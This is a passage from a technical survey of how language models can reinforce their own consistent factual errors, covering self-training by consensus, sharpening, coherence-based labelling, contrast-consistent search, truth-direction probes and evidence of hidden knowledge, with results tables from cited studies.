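A more thorough solution is to use a check that doesn't depend on how many samples agree, such as running a program or checking a proof. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verification with external tools among the proposed remedies for a wrong consensus that reinforces itself.

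### Sharpening and hidden knowledge

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains in general terms why such training can work. It defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of. Sharpening improves performance if those responses also tend to be the best ones. The model then has "hidden knowledge", because it gives good responses higher probability than others even though it rarely produces them.

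A model that always picks the most likely next token can still miss its most probable response. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The more likely beginning leads to two endings with equal probability, so each complete solution has a probability of 30%. The less likely beginning leads to one particular ending 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. The model misses it because it starts with the 60% beginning. Searching through all the possibilities takes far too much computation for long solutions, but training can make the model produce its most probable solutions directly.

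If the model's most probable response is wrong, sharpening makes the model give it more often, just as it would a correct one. This account therefore explains both the early gains and the consistent errors in the 100-question example. It doesn't by itself explain a model that answers 0 to everything, since 0 was not initially the model's most probable answer.

### Searching for labels that fit together

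Majority voting picks an answer to each question separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead looks for a set of labels that support each other across a whole dataset. In the version designed for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels every example, and the algorithm resolves any logical contradictions. It then divides the data into parts and, for each part, trains the model on the labels for all the others and has it relabel the part left out. Finally, it resolves any new contradictions and repeats the process. The algorithm keeps a label if the model can predict it from the other labels and the label doesn't contradict them.

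The logical checks rule out labelling every statement "true", which would make each label perfectly predictable, but they don't rule out every wrong solution. For a dataset of statements about science and history that includes common misconceptions, one set of labels could mark what is true and another what most people believe. Both sets follow a simple pattern, and both can give opposite labels to a statement and its negation. If popular belief is easier for the pretrained model to predict, the method will choose the wrong set.

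*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states the condition for success more formally by treating the pretrained model as a prior (a starting estimate of which patterns of answers are likely). It shows that the approach succeeds when this prior is close to the process that generated the data. It notes that such methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels, which suggests that the condition sometimes holds. But coherence among the model's own labels can't show whether it holds on a new task.

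### Training on reworded questions

Training can also reward a model for giving the same answer when a question is reworded. He and colleagues describe one such method, Co-Reward, which compares each answer with the majority answers to the original question and to a reworded version. This helps if a mistake depends on the wording, but if a misconception produces the majority answer to both versions, the method rewards that wrong answer twice.

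In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and consistency separately. They trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause another model to answer incorrectly. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and tested the fine-tuned model on up to eight new paraphrases per question. The table shows the results for paraphrases written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

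| | SimpleQuestions, before → after | PopQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual paraphrases | 21.6% → 26.3% | 15.9% → 17.9% |
| Right on every paraphrase | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Right on at least one paraphrase | 42.0% → 36.0% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

The same pattern appeared whichever of the four models wrote the test paraphrases. The number of questions answered correctly under every wording rose much more than average accuracy, while the number answered correctly under at least one wording fell. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became better at using facts it had already learned, rather than learning new ones.

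Subtracting the second row from the third gives the share of questions that the model got right under some wordings and wrong under others. On SimpleQuestions, this share fell by 18.7 points, from 36.3% to 17.6%. The share right under every wording rose by 12.6 points, and the share wrong under every wording rose by 6.1. On balance, about two thirds of the drop went to questions that were always right and one third to questions that were always wrong. On PopQA, the split was about 70% to 30%. The questions that were always wrong need not reflect consistent errors, since the model could give a different wrong answer to each paraphrase, but checking whether it is right under some wordings and wrong under others would no longer reveal these failures.

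## Interpretability evidence: is the truth represented when the answer is wrong?

A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital may have learned the wrong fact, or its internal activations may represent Canberra as the capital even though it outputs "Sydney". Comparing answers can't distinguish these cases, because the output is the same in both. If the activations do represent Canberra, someone with access to them might recover the right answer from the model itself. Otherwise, the correction has to come from another source.

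Researchers look for such hidden answers with probes. A linear probe takes the activations φ(x) that a model produces for a text x, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here θ is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true and false statements lie at opposite ends of this direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

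### Finding truth from consistency alone

Probes usually learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the idea that truth obeys logical rules that few other features inside a model obey. It has four steps:

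1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Choose the weights that give the lowest average loss over all the questions.

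The loss for one question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises that and is zero only if at least one of the two texts gets a probability of zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
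|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the lowest possible loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate.

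"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally common. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as that of the models' answers when the prompt changed.

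To test whether CCS could find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model did not fall; it was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. UnifiedQA therefore seems to have represented the right answer while giving a wrong one. However, the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in a similar way, so the unusual prompt, rather than the false answers, may have confused UnifiedQA.

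The ten datasets also require little factual recall. In most of them, the model classifies a text in the prompt or draws conclusions from it, for example by judging whether a film review is positive.

### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can minimize the loss as well as truth does. Suppose each film review comes with a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice. A probe could assign a probability of 1 to whichever of "It is positive" and "It is negative" matches Alice's opinion, and 0 to the other. The two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, even if Alice is wrong about every review. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

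The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, the researchers added Alice's opinions at random to reviews and trained CCS probes on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many probes learned to detect which word it was.

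In a subtler experiment, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and asked for the topic of a new text without saying what she thought the topic was. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Chinchilla may not represent Alice's beliefs at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the probe in the first experiment might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the one earlier in the prompt. Whether the probe detects Alice's beliefs or only this match, it isn't detecting the truth.

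The consistency loss may also contribute little to CCS's success. Burns and colleagues found that a standard method that has no consistency requirement, and simply finds the direction along which the activations vary most, was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS. CCS may work because truth is often the most prominent difference between the two texts, and fail when something else is more prominent.

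#### Replies

One reply, from a separate essay by Burns, is that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that there are so few. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent under negation.

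*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distractions instead, by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. If the reviews Alice likes form one group and those she dislikes form another, normalising removes the difference between the groups. This should help less with popular misconceptions, because popular belief agrees with the truth on most questions and so the two don't form separate groups.

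Adding more logical rules to the loss would exclude features like "Banana", but not a coherent set of false beliefs. CCS therefore has the same weakness as logical tests of a model's answers.

### Truth directions learned from labels

Labels avoid part of this problem by specifying which feature the probe should find. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on labelled statements about six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, then tested them on negated versions of the statements. A probe that had only learned to detect that "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" belong together would fail this test, because it would classify the false statement "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true.

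| Llama model | Topics on which the probes also worked for negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, though they differ in more than size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did much better than a Llama 2 model of almost the same size. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard.

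Bao and colleagues tested statements joined by "and" or "or" on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can't show a trend with capability. Probes trained on single statements worked for both kinds of combination, but less well for "or" on three of the topics. Probes trained on a copy of the model with random weights had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the trained model's probes were detecting something it had learned.

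These statements are mostly about simple facts that a capable model has probably learned correctly. The results show that such a model represents "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "Canberra is not Australia's capital" as opposites. A model that had wrongly learned that the capital is Sydney could do the same with statements about Sydney.

The probes were much less reliable on the model's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered a set of TriviaQA questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of the answers were right. A probe trained on the simple statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were right. So the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4.

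*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes for truth directions transfer much less well to new tasks when those tasks require even a few steps of reasoning.

### Right answers behind repeated errors

*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, the source of the "Caerleon" example, directly studies recurring errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and called a model consistently incorrect on a question if at least half of the answers were the same wrong one. They then used a probe trained on labelled answers to choose one of the 30. The table covers the consistently incorrect cases in which the right answer appeared at least once.

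| Model | Random sample is right | Probe's choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22% | 43% |

By this measure, the probe recovered 27–53% of these errors, whereas majority voting recovers none of them. But the random baseline may be too easy to beat. When 29 samples are "Caerleon" and one is the correct answer, "Blaenavon", a random sample is right 3% of the time. A probe that gave each town a score unrelated to the truth would rank "Blaenavon" higher half the time, because it would be comparing two names rather than choosing among 30 samples.

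The overall benefit was small. Across all the TriviaQA questions, choosing answers by probe instead of majority vote raised accuracy by four percentage points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and two for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It made no difference for the base Llama model and lowered accuracy by three points for the base Mistral model.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on a model's activations to predict, from a single answer, how the model would answer over 30 samples. On TriviaQA, the probes were much better at predicting that the model would give many different answers (AUROC 0.84–0.90) than that it would consistently repeat a mistake (0.59–0.67).

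#### Answers that never appear

The probe cannot find the right answer if it is missing from all 30 samples, so its recovery rate on those errors is zero by definition. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Inside-Out* by adding the right answer themselves. They drew 1,000 samples for each of about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

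*Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer, or internal, such as a probe's output. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

For example, they asked Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. It ranked five correctly when it had to judge whether each answer was true, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

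On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best external score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. When the right answer was added to the samples for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in about one in six cases, or 9% of all questions. Not all of the questions the model never answered correctly are consistent errors, because a model can fail 1,000 times by giving many different wrong answers.

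This is stronger evidence than choosing among 30 samples, since the probe had to score the right answer above every wrong one the model had produced. The probe can't have succeeded just by giving high scores to answers the model tends to give, because the model never gave the added answers. But those answers came from a curated database, and some of the samples may have been garbled or invented names. Adding wrong names from the same database would test whether the probe just scores real names higher.

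Drawing more samples can't make use of this knowledge. Using a probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% with the right answer added to the pool.

#### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used a model's answers, instead of its activations, to determine what it knew. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same question after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly.

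Between 10% and 40% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Removing the introduction restores the right answer for every error in the study, so a test with varied prompts could catch these errors even when resampling the same prompt would not. The study leaves out confident errors on facts that the model doesn't know, so it can't show how common each kind of error is.

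Errors by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 were at least as likely to have high certainty as errors by the 9-billion-parameter version, and in some cases slightly more likely. Instruction tuning had a clearer effect. In one setting, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. High-certainty errors also tended to occur on the same questions under different introductions. For the tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the sets of high-certainty errors under two introductions overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors.

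### Larger and newer models

Evidence on larger models comes mainly from their outputs. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, analysed 4 million responses from 13 models to separate facts a model never learned from facts it failed to recall. They conclude that GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models of 2025, had learned 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark. The models still often failed to recall those facts, but recovered many of them by reasoning before answering. By that estimate, any error rate above 5% on this benchmark must include errors on facts the model had learned.

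In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), instruction-tuned models gave substantial probability to the right answer in 16–47% of the cases where they answered wrongly. The share rose steadily with model size. The paper attributes these errors to instruction tuning, which concentrates a model's probability on fewer of the possible answers.

The confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied differ because the model had at least 95% confidence in each wrong answer, which left little probability for any other. There was no early sign of these errors inside the model, and they settled in its late layers the same way correct recall does.

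*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case of consistent error. A model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and half of the conclusions did not. It answered "YES" every time, so it was right exactly 50% of the time, yet a probe could read the correct verdict from its activations. The information was lost between the final activations and the answer. Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem.

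An error like this may be easy to repair. If the model assigns slightly less probability to "YES" when the conclusion is false, moving the threshold between the two answers would recover the verdict. Burns and colleagues gained about five percentage points this way. Moving the threshold would not fix a misconception, because the model assigns more probability to the wrong answer on that particular question.

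### What a probe detects

A probe that predicts errors may be detecting whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate errors with no basis in what the model has learned from errors caused by misleading associations in its training data. They argue that errors of the second kind internally resemble correct recall, since both depend on strong associations. Answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital is a likely example, because the city and the country so often appear together.

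Yet the probes that Tan and colleagues trained detected consistent errors fairly well. They may have done this partly by detecting hard questions. If a model is usually wrong about obscure towns, a probe can flag "Caerleon" as an error because the question is about an obscure town, even if the probe has no information about the right answer.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes checking this by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations on the same question. Whatever the second model's activations can predict doesn't depend on anything private to the first. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty directly. Across different questions, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little information beyond difficulty and other simple signals, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.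 Gekhman and colleagues rank answers to the same question, so difficulty can't explain their rankings.

Researchers still disagree about how much a model's activations reveal beyond its output. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tries to explain why models hallucinate answers they can decode, while the full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ends with "Mostly Not".

Bao and colleagues caution that their probes may detect the overlap between what is true and what people widely believe. If the people who label the training statements share a misconception, the probe will learn to classify it as true. Where nobody knows the answers, there are no labels to train on, which is the problem CCS was meant to address. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the model's own output probabilities on another, unless the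 two tasks needed similar skills.

Finally, a probe can extract information that the model never uses when it answers. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) did this for the confidence that models state in words. It identified a small set of components that drive overconfidence, and adjusting them while the model was running made the model's stated confidence more accurate. A similar experiment on consistent errors would strengthen the signal that a probe reads as "true" and check whether the wrong answer "Sydney" changes to "Canberra" while correct answers stay the same.
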